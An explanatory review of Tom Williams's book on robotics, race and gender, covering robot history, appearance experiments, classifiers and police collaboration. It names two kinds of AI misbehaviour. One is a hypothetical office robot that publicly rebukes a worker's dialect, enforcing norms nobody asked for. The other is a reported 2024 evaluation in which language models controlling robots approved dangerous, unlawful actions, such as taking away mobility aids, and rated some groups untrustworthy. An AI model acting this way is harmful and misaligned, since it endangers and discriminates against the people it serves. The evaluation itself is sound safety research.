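# Tom Williams's "Degrees of Freedom: On Robotics and Social Justice"

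## The book and the account of power it uses

*Degrees of Freedom: On Robotics and Social Justice* is a book by Tom Williams, a computer scientist at the Colorado School of Mines. MIT Press published it in December 2025. The title is an engineering term for the number of independent ways a machine can move. Williams argues that robotics tends to reinforce white patriarchal systems of power, and that the people who build robots could work against those systems instead. The book covers how robots look, how they think and act, how they perceive people, and where people use them. Its argument depends on an account of power that Williams takes from the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins.

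### How Williams came to write it

Williams earned a joint doctorate in computer science and cognitive science at Tufts University in 2017 and now directs the Mines Interactive Robotics Research Lab. An OSU Robotics notice for a talk on *Degrees of Freedom* (2025) describes his research as work on robots that converse in ordinary language and take account of social and moral context. This work belongs to human-robot interaction (HRI), the field that studies how people and robots communicate, work together and affect one another. Williams criticizes robotics as an established researcher in it, with early-career grants from the National Science Foundation, NASA and the US Air Force.

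One origin of the book is a visit Williams made to Bremen in 2016, when he was a doctoral student. He tells the story in the book's introduction and retold it in a June 2025 interview with the podcast AI for All Tomorrows. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence was holding an open day, and one exhibit was AILA, a robot intended for work in space. *Female Space Robot Learns to Move Like a Human*, an article on Space.com, describes its female figure, molded hairdo and large dark eyes. Williams asked a technician why the robot had a chest, and the technician answered that it made room for more computer chips. An early reviewer of the manuscript thought it unfair to rely on a technician's remark, so Williams wrote to one of the lead designers. The designer replied that the feminine form was "a cheap hack to attract attention", in words Williams quoted from memory in the interview.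 The reply also included the team's board of female robots from science fiction, on which they had drawn a "line of shame" with sex robots on the far side.

The evidence is one robot and one half-remembered email, so it can't show how often designers do such things. Williams also grants that a female space robot might slightly challenge the idea that space is men's work. But the story does count against the common assumption that designers fall into gendered designs without noticing, since these designers knew and had a board.

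Williams told AI for All Tomorrows that designing a course on race and computing at Mines, and the conversations that came out of it, pushed him toward the book. He taught the course after taking part in Cultural Competence in Computing, a program based at Duke University that trains computer science teachers to build courses on such subjects. Race seemed the urgent subject because so few people in robotics were writing about it that he reckoned one could count them on "a hand and a half". When asked what it was like to write this history as a white man, he said that Collins's work stresses the importance of white men taking part. Otherwise, he said, people assume that such topics belong to scholars from marginalized groups, and use that assumption to undercut them.

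Williams (2025) gives a blunter motive in a newsletter post, *Degrees of Freedom Update 3*. He calls roboticists "woefully unprepared" for ethical questions that are already arising, because most of them don't know the questions or the history behind them. He points to companies putting the first interactive robots into homes, the public argument over face recognition and language models, and police forces that have begun working directly with roboticists. The post cites no survey of what roboticists know, so his claim should be treated as the judgment of someone who has spent years among them.

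Williams told the podcast that he most wanted to reach the next generation of robot designers, such as a college senior or graduate student in a technology ethics class, and that nobody should need any knowledge of robotics to follow the book. The paperback costs $75, which is a lot for students, but MIT Press had also planned to release a free PDF on the publication date, December 9. Williams writes in *Update 12* that a problem with the publisher's open-access system delayed the PDF by five weeks, into January 2026. Teachers can now download the whole book or single chapters, and Williams offers them schedules in *Degrees of Freedom Update 9* that range from six one-hour classes to fifty.

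### The matrix of domination

Collins's account of power is closely related to intersectionality, which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw set out in 1989. One of Crenshaw's cases, retold in Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (2018), concerned Black women who worked at General Motors. The court found no discrimination against women, since the company hired white women, and too little evidence of discrimination against Black people in general. The women had a real grievance, but the law treated each category separately and did not cover discrimination against them specifically as Black women.

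In *Black Feminist Thought*, Collins used the term "matrix of domination" for the way race, class and gender interlock. She chose those three because they had the greatest effect on most Black women's lives, and she acknowledged that other systems of oppression have the same effect on other people. Costanza-Chock quotes her as saying that people experience and resist oppression on three levels: their personal biography, the cultural context of their group or community, and social institutions. Her theory includes resistance from the start, which matters for a book meant to offer remedies as well as complaints.

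Williams uses a version with four domains instead of the three levels. According to *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025), a study of biased language in library and museum catalogs, the structural domain organizes oppression and privilege, the disciplinary domain manages them, the hegemonic domain justifies them, and the interpersonal domain is where people experience them. Williams calls the hegemonic domain "cultural".

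Strictly speaking, the matrix and the domains are two ideas. The matrix concerns which systems of oppression interlock, while the domains concern where power operates. Hill Collins (2017), in *The Difference That Power Makes*, discusses them under separate headings and presents the "domains-of-power framework" as a tool for analyzing power relations. Writers on technology tend to treat them as one idea and call it the matrix, as Williams does.

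*Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) takes the framework from Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's book *Data Feminism* and uses the domains to explain why some people get worse health care than others. Each domain also has a counterpart in robotics.

- Interpersonal power works through everyday dealings between people. A doctor who brushes aside what a Black woman reports about her own body is exercising it. In robotics the standard case is a robot that talks someone into doing something, and a column in *Communications of the ACM* puts influence first among its three ethical concerns about robots that use language.
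- Cultural power works through norms, stereotypes and shared images. The doctor may be drawing on a stereotype about Black women that long predates the appointment. AILA's figure drew on science fiction's stock of sexualized female robots.
- Disciplinary power works through rules, classification and surveillance that keep people in line. In a hospital it might take the form of a triage rule that sends some patients to the back of the queue. A robot whose software sorts the people in front of it by race or gender is doing something comparable, and Williams (2023) questioned whether robots should represent or recognize such characteristics at all.
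- Structural power works through institutions and laws. A discriminatory policy on access to health care belongs here. So, for Williams, does a roboticist's decision whether to work with the police.

In all four cases, people hold the power. The robot may do the persuading or sorting, but Williams focuses on the power roboticists exercise through it when they choose its face, training set or customer.

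Costanza-Chock had applied Collins's ideas to design some years earlier, starting from an airport scanner in Detroit. Its operator must press a button for male or female, and the software then compares the traveler's body with a statistical norm for that sex and highlights any deviations. Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and trans, sets off the alarm whichever button is pressed, and the rules then call for a body search by an agent who is either a man or a woman. This can happen without any ill will at the checkpoint, because the button, the data and the search procedure are all based on the assumption that there are two sorts of body. Costanza-Chock also asks about AI at each of Collins's three levels: whether an account form offers only two genders, which communities an automated moderation system suppresses, and how funders, companies and universities shape what engineers build.

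Williams (2024) applied the approach to robotics in a conference paper that proposed "Matrix-Guided Technology Power Analysis", a method for identifying what types of power technologists wield in each domain. The method is also meant to identify which social and historical forces set a technology on its default course and what other courses were open to it, which is why a book about present-day robots spends so much time on the nineteenth century.

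### Has robotics neglected three of the four domains?

Williams told AI for All Tomorrows that roboticists who discuss social power have "pretty much only" discussed the interpersonal kind. They ask whether a robot can persuade a person to do something, for good or ill, and his own laboratory has published a lot of that work. They have said far less about the stereotypes a robot's appearance may reinforce, the categories built into its perception, or the institutions that buy it. *From Actuators to Action*, by Zhu, Lucena and colleagues, also describes the four domains as broader than what robotics typically considers, but Williams co-wrote it, so it adds little independent support.

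This description of the field looks roughly right, though Williams gave no count of papers in the interview and named some of the exceptions himself. He said HRI researchers have become much better at discussing gender over the past ten or fifteen years. They used to ask mainly whether men and women respond differently to a robot, and now they bring feminist ideas into robot design. Katie Winkle and colleagues had already adapted *Data Feminism* for HRI, going well beyond persuasion to ask who gets to design robots and who benefits. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on how people assign blame when robots make mistakes, used the four domains shortly before the book came out.

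A narrower version of the claim is easier to defend, namely that HRI research bore on the disciplinary domain all along, but the field did not habitually treat the decisions involved as exercises of power. Williams (2023) observes that significant parts of the HRI literature rely on, or promote, robots that can reason about people's age, gender and cultural background. A researcher who trains a gender classifier, for example, decides which genders the robot can assign to people, whether or not the word "power" appears in the paper.

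*Who is responsible?* remarks that more accurate models have replaced the matrix of domination, but still uses it to help distinguish between sources of influence. It adds that the domains blend into each other, since blaming a robot involves both personal dealings and cultural expectations. This matters little for Williams's purposes, because a designer can check more than one domain. For example, a robot with a woman's voice that persuades a customer to spend more can belong to two domains at once. A more serious limit is that designers can use the domains only to decide where to look. The book needs history and experiments to establish whether a particular robot reinforces a stereotype, and how strongly.

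### How the book is laid out

Several chapter titles in *Degrees of Freedom* (Williams, 2025) are robotics terms. A bounding box is the rectangle that vision software draws around an object it has detected, and an end effector is the tool at the end of a robot's arm. "Black Servos, White Masks" plays on Frantz Fanon's *Black Skin, White Masks*. The domains and lengths below come from Williams's newsletter, and the lengths are his own round figures.

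| Chapter | Subject | Domain | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Secret Agents | Main concepts and the matrix | Introduces all four | 25 |
| 2. Black Servos, White Masks | History of robots, race and gender | Cultural | 45 |
| 3. Identity Crisis | Robots' appearance, identity and speech | Cultural | 45 |
| 4. Control System | Robots' moral reasoning | Disciplinary | 25 |
| 5. Bounding Box | Speech recognition and computer vision | Disciplinary | 30 |
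| 6. End Effector | Robots in policing | Structural | 45 |
| 7. Future Tense | Conclusion | None | 10 |

Interpersonal power gets no chapter of its own, which makes sense if the field has already covered it. Cultural power gets the most space, about 90 of 225 pages. The book examines structural power through a single case, the police, and calls for what Williams names abolitionist robotics, which refuses to support policing. A reader who accepts chapter 6 would still have to work out how far its argument applies to other institutions, such as armies, employers and immigration agencies.

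Chapters 2 to 6 have three parts each. Typically the first gives the history a reader needs, the second describes how robots reinforce unequal power today because of that history, and the third explores possible ways forward. Chapter 2 fits this pattern loosely, since its last part, according to the course plan Williams published, covers gender, the politics of visibility and countries beyond the United States. From chapter 3 onward, the last part has the same three headings, "Revising", "Rethinking" and "Ripping Up".

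Williams described revising, rethinking and ripping up to AI for All Tomorrows as different depths of change. Revising means continuing to work within the current approach while avoiding its worst results. Rethinking means questioning some of its default assumptions without abandoning it. Ripping up means going back to the history and asking where robotics might have gone if people had never made those assumptions. With a police robot, for example, someone revising might limit its use, someone rethinking might ask why the job needs a robot, and someone ripping up would begin by asking whether the job needs police. Williams says that most of these problems have no simple fix, and that some of the answers aren't technical, such as whom a company hires for its design team.

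The book focuses on race and gender, with less attention to class and sexuality. Williams gives two reasons for this choice. He says that concerns about race and gender have been part of robotics from its beginnings, race especially because of the connection with slavery. He also says they are unusually visible in robots, which often have bodies that depict people and do jobs that people do. He acknowledges that the second reason is limited, because arguments about a robot's looks apply to humanoids and hardly at all to machines shaped like birds or dogs. The book still covers robot dogs because police use them.

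The book centers on the United States because Williams traces the modern robot imaginary, the shared cultural picture of what a robot is, to American slavery and its aftermath. Dutch scientists told him after a talk that race was an American problem, a view he calls ahistorical. But he says that robotics in Japan grew from a different reaction to the same early fiction, and that the history he tells is most relevant in the United States.

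## How robot design carries a history of race and gender

Williams argues that today's robots get their looks and their jobs from stories that Americans began telling as slavery ended. He told AI for All Tomorrows that the idea of automata is far older, and that Aristotle wrote of them as a replacement for slaves, though nobody then treated this as an engineering project. Later craftsmen built automata for art, ritual and stage magic, not for work. Williams dates the start of the modern robot imaginary to 1868, when an American invention and an American story brought engineering and fiction together. Since Aristotle had already linked automata with slaves, American history can't be the origin of that link, but it may explain how race became part of it.

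### From the steam man to the factory robot

Zadoc Dederick and Isaac Grass of Newark, New Jersey, received a patent on March 24, 1868 for a "Steam Carriage", a man-shaped walking steam engine that pulled a cart (Siglé, 2021, *From monsters to mediators*). It wore a mustache, gloves, a vest and a jacket. Dederick said the clothes and human shape were meant to avoid frightening horses, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The Steam-Powered Robot of 1868*. He also promised cheap labor from the machine, saying that 20 cents' worth of coal "will work him for a day", according to Betsy Golden Kellem in History.com.

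The literary scholar Taylor Evans explains the costume differently. As Williams summarizes it in *Degrees of Freedom Update 7*, the inventors likely modeled the steam man on Zip Coon, a minstrel dandy whom white performers played in blackface to mock Black Americans. The fancy clothes fit both this explanation and Dederick's story about the horses, and both could be true. But Evans is interpreting a costume, and Williams quotes nothing from the inventors to confirm the interpretation.

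The evidence is better for the first robot story. In August 1868 Edward Ellis published *The Steam Man of the Prairies*, a dime novel in which a boy inventor drives a steam man west to find gold and scare off Native Americans. Ellis gives the machine a black iron face with "a tremendous grinning mouth". In another passage the body is glossy black and the face, meant to be flesh-colored, has come out "a fearful red". The critic Bill Brown reads the steam man as a slave whom his owner has finally mastered, and each breakdown as a hint of revolt. Siglé adds that the red face connects the machine to the novel's "red skins". Brown's reading is an interpretation, but not a far-fetched one for a novel published three years after the Civil War.

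Williams told the podcast that the patent directly inspired the novel. Siglé quotes a critic who says only "possibly", but Ellis grew up in New Jersey and the dates are close. The novel's influence on American fiction is easier to establish. Rival publishers copied it for decades, and historians trace this line of boy-inventor stories forward to *Amazing Stories*, the magazine that launched science fiction as a genre in 1926.

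Williams turns next to *L'Ève future* (1886), a French novel by Auguste Villiers de l'Isle-Adam about an artificial woman, which popularized the word "android". He reads it as a reaction against women's suffrage and counts it among the works the steam man inspired. The second claim is the weakest in his account, since he gave no evidence on the podcast that Villiers knew American dime novels, but the novel belongs in a history of gendered robots even if the steam man didn't inspire it.

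The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who took it from *robota*, forced labor. Čapek's robots are organic beings made to work, and the play calls them slaves and includes abolitionist characters. The play is less explicit about race. The philosopher Robert Sparrow told Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* that Čapek put the robots in the position of a racialized underclass, though he didn't give them dark skin. White actors played them in Hradec Králové, in New York in 1922 and on the BBC in 1938. Williams argues that this casting established an odd combination, in which robots look and behave white while doing the work that earlier stories had assigned to mechanical replacements for Black slaves. He grants that a Czech play with human actors would have had white robots anyway. Accidental casting can still shape what later audiences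 expect, but that is hard to prove.

The American company Westinghouse made the connection with race explicit in 1930, when it exhibited a robot it called Rastus, with black rubber skin and caricatured features. An excerpt in PopMatters from Dustin Abnet's *The American Robot* describes its overalls and pail hat and traces its name to a minstrel character. Williams says that Westinghouse invited people to shoot an apple off its head. Abnet writes that Rastus looked nothing like the hulking metal robots of its day, so it wasn't typical of American robots.

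Williams's discussion of Isaac Asimov, who coined the word "robotics", relies on the phrase "good healthy slave complexes" from "Runaround" (1942). That story was the first to set out Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. A character uses the phrase to describe some antiquated robots that call him "Master", and explains that their makers were trying to reassure a public that wanted robots banned. Williams told the podcast that Asimov's characters use the phrase for the laws themselves. This stretches the phrase's meaning a little, though a law of obedience is close to a slave complex. Williams also points out that Asimov credited the laws to his editor, John W. Campbell, whom Williams calls a notorious apologist for slavery.

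The path from Asimov to the factory is well documented. The inventor George Devol and the engineer Joseph Engelberger met at a cocktail party in 1956 and bonded over Asimov's stories, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in RobotShop's *In 1961, the First Robot Arm Punched In*. Engelberger's company, Unimation, then built the first industrial robots. Asked what they were for, Engelberger reportedly said that they served a purpose "since we can't have slaves or kick around black people anymore". A remark so damning needs a traceable source, but Williams gives no date or occasion for it in the newsletter, and he quoted it in slightly different words on the podcast.

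Other accounts of Engelberger's aims are kinder. Assembly Magazine's obituary credits him with wanting to spare people "dirty, dull and dangerous" tasks. A Unimation brochure from about 1971, now in the collection of The Henry Ford, is titled *Shake Hands with Our New Volunteer for the Dirty Work*. These aims are compatible with the remark, because a worker that takes the worst jobs and can't refuse them isn't a volunteer. Others talked this way too. Williams cites an example from Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, a 1950s popular science piece that promised readers personal slaves again by 1965. But Engelberger's robot was a mechanical arm with no face or skin, so his remark is evidence about the job people imagined for robots, but it doesn't explain why so many humanoid robots are white.

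### Engkey and AILA

Engkey was a squat robot that taught English in South Korean classrooms, with a screen showing an animated white woman's face. Teachers in the Philippines, most of them women, controlled it remotely, and software mapped their expressions onto the animated face. Adults told the children that the robot worked by itself. Williams takes the case from the scholar Anna Romina Guevarra. He attributes the choice of face to a Korean stereotype that the "correct" English teacher is a young white woman, and traces both the stereotype and the supply of Filipina teachers to American imperialism.

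Engkey is a strong case because the women did the teaching while the children saw somebody else, a harm that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to white plastic. Hidden operators are still common. Miller (2026), who spent a year with a robotics lab, describes in *Behind the Curtain* a conference speaker hugging a humanoid robot while an operator with a headset controlled it from out of sight. But Engkey's face came from ideas about English teachers, and it would make just as much sense if Ellis had never written about a steam man.

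The German space robot AILA is more directly connected to fiction through its designers' board of female robots. According to Williams, the designer also said that the team wanted attention because the engineering was going badly. DFKI's own page, *AILA*, gives the main design goal as light arms that could carry a lot for their weight, which doesn't require the chest or hairstyle AILA was given. NASA's Robonaut 2, built for similar work, didn't have a neutral body either. *Female Space Robot Learns to Move Like a Human* points out that it has broad shoulders and a head like a space helmet.

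### Objections to the history

Some roboticists defend Engelberger personally. One reviewer of a paper that Williams wrote with a historian called its treatment of Engelberger unfair, having dealt with him in the 1980s and never heard him say anything racist. Williams replies that the record is explicit and attributes the resistance partly to hero worship. He is right that good manners toward one colleague prove little, but he would do better to say when and where Engelberger made the remark.

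A more serious objection comes from Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist who studies people and robots in Europe and Asia. He told Scientific American that American frameworks dominate the debate, and that race has not emerged as a significant factor in his own fieldwork. Williams accepts part of this, and uses Japan to show that robotics could have developed differently. He says that after *R.U.R.*, Japanese engineers explicitly rejected the future it depicted and set out to make robots that were friends rather than tools. Their first robot did no work and was made for social interaction. He doesn't name it, but the description fits Gakutensoku, which the biologist Makoto Nishimura exhibited in 1928.

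Japan's later history complicates the contrast, because the country took up Engelberger's robots with enthusiasm. Kawasaki partnered with Unimation in 1968, and AMT, a manufacturing trade association, credits that partnership with starting the Japanese robot industry. A Kawasaki manager interviewed for Red Hat's *Robot as Maker* attributes the country's ease with robots to animism, the belief that everything has a soul. Williams also says that some of the American patterns appear in Japan. The comparison still shows that people didn't all respond to *R.U.R.* in the same way, which is most of what Williams needs it to show.

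Engineering alone explains some designs. Four legs balance better than two, and a small four-legged robot is easier to sell to a laboratory than Boston Dynamics's earlier mule-sized machines. Williams agrees, and thinks the company arrived at the shape first and called it a dog afterward. But he argues that the name then influenced the engineering, since programmers gave the machine doglike behavior to match.

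One objection is that an idea's origin need not affect how people use it now. A designer can choose white plastic without having heard of Rastus. Williams answers with recent examples, such as influencers who greeted Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, as a replacement for Black women in domestic work. Those posts show that some of the public still make the old association, but not that Tesla's designers do. Researchers have to test how people respond to a robot's appearance to find out whether it has racial effects today.

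### Do people give robots a race or a gender?

Most humanoid robots are white in color. Sparrow (2019), in *Robotics has a race problem*, examined 125 humanoids from a database of robots in laboratories around the world. Of these, 61 were entirely white, 21 almost entirely white and eight mostly white. Only three were mainly black or brown. He concludes that people probably see between 66% and 72% of them as racially White.

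Sparrow argues that designers' intentions don't settle how people see a robot, even if the designers chose white plastic just because it looks futuristic. He adds that science fiction's clean white future was itself partly a future without people of color. Christoph Bartneck, a robotics researcher in New Zealand, is wary of taking this too far: "Nobody cares about the color of your washing machine." Sparrow agrees about washing machines, but his claim covers only robots that look human enough for people to treat them socially, and he thinks experiments should decide whether it is right.

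In the best-known experiment, from 2018, Bartneck and his colleagues adapted the shooter-bias task, a video game in which players have a split second to decide whether to shoot a figure holding either a gun or a harmless object. Players shoot armed Black figures faster than armed white ones, and are slower to hold fire on unarmed Black figures than on unarmed white ones. The researchers found the same pattern with dark and light robots. But the bias disappeared when they added a brown robot in a follow-up, Scientific American reports. Perhaps people sort robots by race only when there are two colors. If so, the effect is real but might not appear on a street or in a hospital with many kinds of robot.

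Public comments about lifelike robots also suggest bias. *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities* (2018) compared comments on three robots modeled on women. About 18% of the comments on Nadine, who looks white, were dehumanizing, compared with 42% for Bina48, who looks Black, and 36% for Yangyang, who looks Asian. The gaps are large, but the study included only one robot of each race, and Bina48 is a talking head without a body, which might invite unkind remarks whatever its color.

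He, Zhang and Barfield (2025), in *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, avoided that problem by changing only the color. Their 421 American participants, in nearly equal numbers Black, Latino, white and Asian, saw four scenes without people: a construction site, a hospital, a home tutoring session and a sports field. For each scene, they chose one of six robots, four in human skin tones, one silver and one teal. Light robots did best in the hospital and in tutoring, while dark ones did better in construction and sports.

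A second experiment, with 617 people, put human professionals into the scenes. Each participant saw two workers who fit a stereotype, such as a white hospital worker, and two who didn't, such as a Latino hospital worker. These participants were nearly six times as likely as the first group to choose a robot that matched the worker's skin tone. Part of this may be simple color matching, since people picked from a row of colors just after looking at a worker.

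The participants rarely gave race as a reason. According to Scientific American's account of a companion paper, *Why That Robot?* (2026), they said that white robots looked cleaner for health care and that dark ones wouldn't show dirt on a building site. Those are sensible reasons, and some people surely meant them, but cleanliness doesn't explain why people also wanted light robots for tutoring.

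Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban, however, reported in 2022 that skin tone and sex-typed features had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped a humanoid robot. People seemed to stereotype it as a robot instead. Nearly all the studies that did find an effect used pictures, videos or online tasks, and Obadia doubts that their results carry over to physical robots in ordinary places. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, reviewed 827 studies from the main human-robot interaction conference and found that their participants came mostly from rich, educated Western societies. The evidence suggests that people can racialize a humanoid robot when its color or features prompt them to, but it doesn't yet show how often this happens in daily life.

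The evidence is firmer for gender. Dennler, Kian and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robot Identity*, tested robot voices on 65 people and robot clothing on 93, then showed 273 people videos of a robot working as a medical professional or a hotel receptionist. The robot's voice, clothing and job all reliably changed the gender people perceived. Their combined effect wasn't just the sum of their separate effects, so a designer can't predict the result by testing each cue alone. It is less clear whether a robot's gender changes how people treat it. In earlier studies they list, men finished a sorting task faster with a masculine robot, but a storytelling robot's voice made no difference.

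### Remedies for appearance and voice

The simplest remedy is to build robots that look less uniformly white, but Sparrow thinks this leads to a dilemma. White robots expose their makers to a charge of racism, while Black, Brown or Asian ones risk presenting people of those races as servants, because robots are built to serve. Williams shares this worry and thinks a lot depends on who designs the robots. Some researchers give robots African American Vernacular English as a deliberate anti-racist choice, but when a technology company gave its voice assistant the same dialect, people online compared it to blackface. Optimus, which is mostly white with a black head, shows how little control designers have over how people interpret a robot's race. Some critics saw blackface in it, while Sparrow reads it as white.

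Designers could instead remove identity cues. Williams objects that people would then infer identity from other cues. A phone has no race or gender until it speaks, and people will assign an identity even to a robot with a neutral voice if they associate its job with one group. Dennler and colleagues' finding about jobs supports him. But the color experiments give this remedy more support than Williams allows. In He and colleagues' first experiment, people chose silver or teal about half the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random, so many people will take a robot without a skin tone if offered one. Sparrow also prefers robots that people struggle to assign a race to, though he admits the drawback that social robotics relies on people treating robots as if they were human.

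Another approach is to keep the cues but use them against the stereotype, for example by giving a feminine robot a masculine job. AILA, one such robot, still had a sexualized design, so reversing the job isn't enough. Companies that try this may also lose customers, at least at first. In one study that Dennler and colleagues list, people accepted a security robot more readily when it seemed masculine and a health care robot when it seemed feminine.

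Williams's laboratory has also tried presenting a robot as agender rather than leaving its gender unspecified. A nonbinary student in the lab showed trans and nonbinary people a robot with no clearly gendered body or voice that described itself as using they/them pronouns. The interviewees liked it. They saw a character with an agender identity, and thought it could introduce nonbinary identities to people who might not otherwise encounter them. But they distrusted the motives a large company might have for selling one. They also worried that if every robot were agender, many people would meet agender robots more often than agender humans, and might come to think of agender people as less than human. They wanted agender robots to be one design among many. The interviews can't show whether other users would see the robot the same way, or treat nonbinary people any better after meeting it.

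## Robots that classify, correct and police people

Chapters 4 to 6 of *Degrees of Freedom* turn from how robots look to what they do to people. Williams had argued much of this before in conference papers that set out the reasoning step by step, and in 2026 he made his argument about the police in a newspaper.

### Why an accurate classifier can still do harm

Object recognition is "a labeling problem based on models of known objects", according to a textbook quoted in an essay from the AI Now Institute. A robot that fetches mugs needs a category for mugs and some pictures of them, and a robot that infers race from faces likewise needs a list of races before it meets anyone. Somebody has to decide how many races there are, which pictures belong to each, and what the software should do with a face that fits none of them.

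In his 2023 paper, Williams gave three kinds of reasons against building such robots: ontological (what race and gender are), perceptual (whether a camera can detect them) and deployment-oriented (what happens once people use the robot). He also stressed that these characteristics vary with time and place. Someone whom Americans consider Black may not count as Black in Brazil, and a person's gender may change after a robot has stored it.

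Engineers measure a classifier's accuracy by how often its output matches the labels in a test set. If those labels include only two genders, a classifier can score 100% and still misclassify every nonbinary person, because none of its possible outputs is correct for them. The airport scanner that flags Costanza-Chock has the same flaw. Software that classifies race can learn how the people who labeled the pictures categorized the faces, but even better software couldn't measure race itself, because race is a social category rather than a physical quantity.

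Better accuracy can make things worse, since a system that reliably identifies members of a group is more useful to someone who wants to target them. The blog post *Predatory inclusion* takes its title from Cynthia Khoo's term for this danger.

For other tasks, accuracy does reduce harm. WHYY's *Biased Intelligence* describes a study by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that racial gaps in accuracy are much wider in some face recognition algorithms than in others. Police who choose a better one should accuse fewer innocent people. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) cites audits in which robots' person detectors were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A robot that fails to detect a child might run into them. Williams's argument works against software that classifies people,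 but not against software that only detects whether a person is there.

One objection is that a robot with no concept of race can't correct for racism. In a 2022 version of the argument, Williams called worries about colorblindness reasonable but concluded that the case against robots recognizing race outweighs them. A laboratory can partly address these worries without building a race classifier into the robot, by asking volunteers how they identify and checking whether the robot serves some of them worse.

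The argument has serious drawbacks in other settings. Williams says it raises "troubling questions" about whether robots should understand or produce descriptions of people. If they should not, a robot told to take a parcel to the woman by the window would have to ask who that was. This is a small nuisance in an office, but in a search for a missing person, a description may be all the searchers have.

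### When a robot corrects its user

Engineers give robots moral rules to make them behave acceptably. In a newsletter post about why he wrote the book, Williams claims that methods for controlling robots end up controlling people, often by white and male standards.

For example, suppose a company doesn't want its office robot to swear, so it gives the robot a model of offensive language. The company then extends the rule to people by having the robot object when they use such language. A Black employee jokes with a friend in African American Vernacular English, and the robot announces in front of colleagues that this isn't appropriate at work. Nobody at the company meant to make white office English the standard, but the people who labeled the training examples may have done so by marking ordinary words in the dialect as rude.

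Robots should sometimes correct people. If a manager orders the same robot to insult a woman on the team, most people would want it to refuse, and obeying would also support a norm. The dispute is over who chooses the norms and whether the people subject to them can object. *Voice in the Machine*, a column Williams wrote with colleagues, lists the spread of dominant white, patriarchal norms as a risk that talking robots share with smart speakers. The invented case is consistent with that risk, but it can't show how common such rebukes are.

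Williams also says that race and gender have always been entangled with the moral philosophies that roboticists rely on, which are often theories of universal rules or of best outcomes. In *The Confucian Matador*, Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020) explored an alternative, Confucian ethics, which derives duties from people's roles and relationships. They asked how a robot should reason, what it should say and how it should act. In the office, a robot built this way would consider who was speaking to whom. It might leave two joking friends alone but tell the manager that a good leader doesn't treat a colleague like that, which gives the manager more to reflect on than a prohibition.

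This approach handles context better than a list of banned words does. But a designer still has to decide what makes a good leader or teammate, so changing the moral theory changes the standards while leaving the designer with the power to set them. Confucian tradition also has its own hierarchies, including husband over wife.

### Tests of language models that control robots

Many roboticists now use large language models both to interpret requests and to choose actions. In one method, the robot has a fixed set of actions, and the model estimates how likely each is to help with the task. To bring someone an apple, the robot might find the apple, go to the table and put the apple down. A prejudice in the model's text can therefore affect how the robot moves.

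An earlier study led by Andrew Hundt tested an existing robot algorithm built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to words. The researchers gave it images of people and commands that mentioned a "doctor", a "homemaker" or a "criminal". According to a summary by Azeem and colleagues, the system identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people, and chose women as doctors less often than it chose men. A robot told to find the doctor has to decide who looks like one, so it can produce these disparities without a race classifier.

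Azeem and colleagues extended the work to language models and to tasks closer to everyday human-robot interaction. They first described people to the models by characteristics such as race, gender, disability, nationality and religion, and asked for decisions a robot might need to make, including how close to stand, what expression to show, and whom to rescue or help at home. Models labeled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. The researchers then gave models requests in ordinary language, some of them dangerous or illegal. Every model they tested failed, and the instructions they approved included sexual predation and taking away people's mobility aids.

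The researchers examined the models' answers, not robots moving among people, and a finished robot may have other safeguards. A collision sensor, for example, can stop an arm from hitting somebody, but it won't detect that the robot keeps a little farther away from people the model rates as untrustworthy. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, so the failure rates shouldn't be assumed to apply to current models.

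The study's rule for deployment should remain useful after its results are out of date. If a system fails a safety test, Azeem and colleagues would treat it as unsafe until somebody finds and fixes the cause. When nobody can show that a robot is safe in general, they suggest approving it only for a particular setting. Someone has to enforce such rules, and Azeem and colleagues cite earlier research which found that developers at each stage of the AI supply chain tend to consider fairness somebody else's job. Williams and his colleagues have themselves proposed using language models as quick stand-ins for unfinished robot components in experiments, while warning that the models could produce racist and sexist stereotypes.

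### The case for refusing to work with the police

Mines Magazine's *Building bots to benefit all* reports that Williams wrote an open letter with other Colorado roboticists during the anti-racism protests of 2020. The letter's signatories refused to take part in research with or for law enforcement. In 2023, Williams and Kerstin Haring, a roboticist at the University of Denver, developed a fuller argument for refusal in *No Justice, No Robots*.

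Williams and Haring begin with a definition of trust from the philosopher David Danks. To trust people is to make yourself vulnerable to them because you have good reason to believe their dispositions are suitable. They say that a collaboration needs this kind of trust, so a roboticist should refuse to collaborate if there is good evidence that the police have bad dispositions or too little evidence that they have good ones.

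The obvious risk is misuse. Williams and Haring imagine a roboticist who builds a hospital delivery robot. Someone could in theory use it to push patients down the stairs, but she has no reason to think anyone at the hospital wants to. Misuse is a more realistic worry if she builds a bomb disposal robot for a police department. In June 2018, police in Maine strapped explosives to a robot and used it to bomb the home of a mentally ill resident.

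Collaboration can also lend respectability to people who don't deserve it, even when the technology is harmless. One example is the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who used his funding of research at MIT to clean up his reputation. A university that publicizes its police technology likewise suggests that policing is a good, scientifically supported answer to social problems.

The last risk is to robotics itself, a field dominated by white and Asian men. Students from communities that the police have oppressed may avoid a laboratory that works with the police. The field then loses their perspectives, which makes it more likely to build oppressive tools. The argument is plausible, but Williams and Haring give no data on why students choose or avoid laboratories.

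A roboticist has to consider these risks at the level of the individual officer, the department and policing as an institution. Even if the officer is kind and the department is good, another department may acquire the robot, and the collaboration still makes the whole institution look better.

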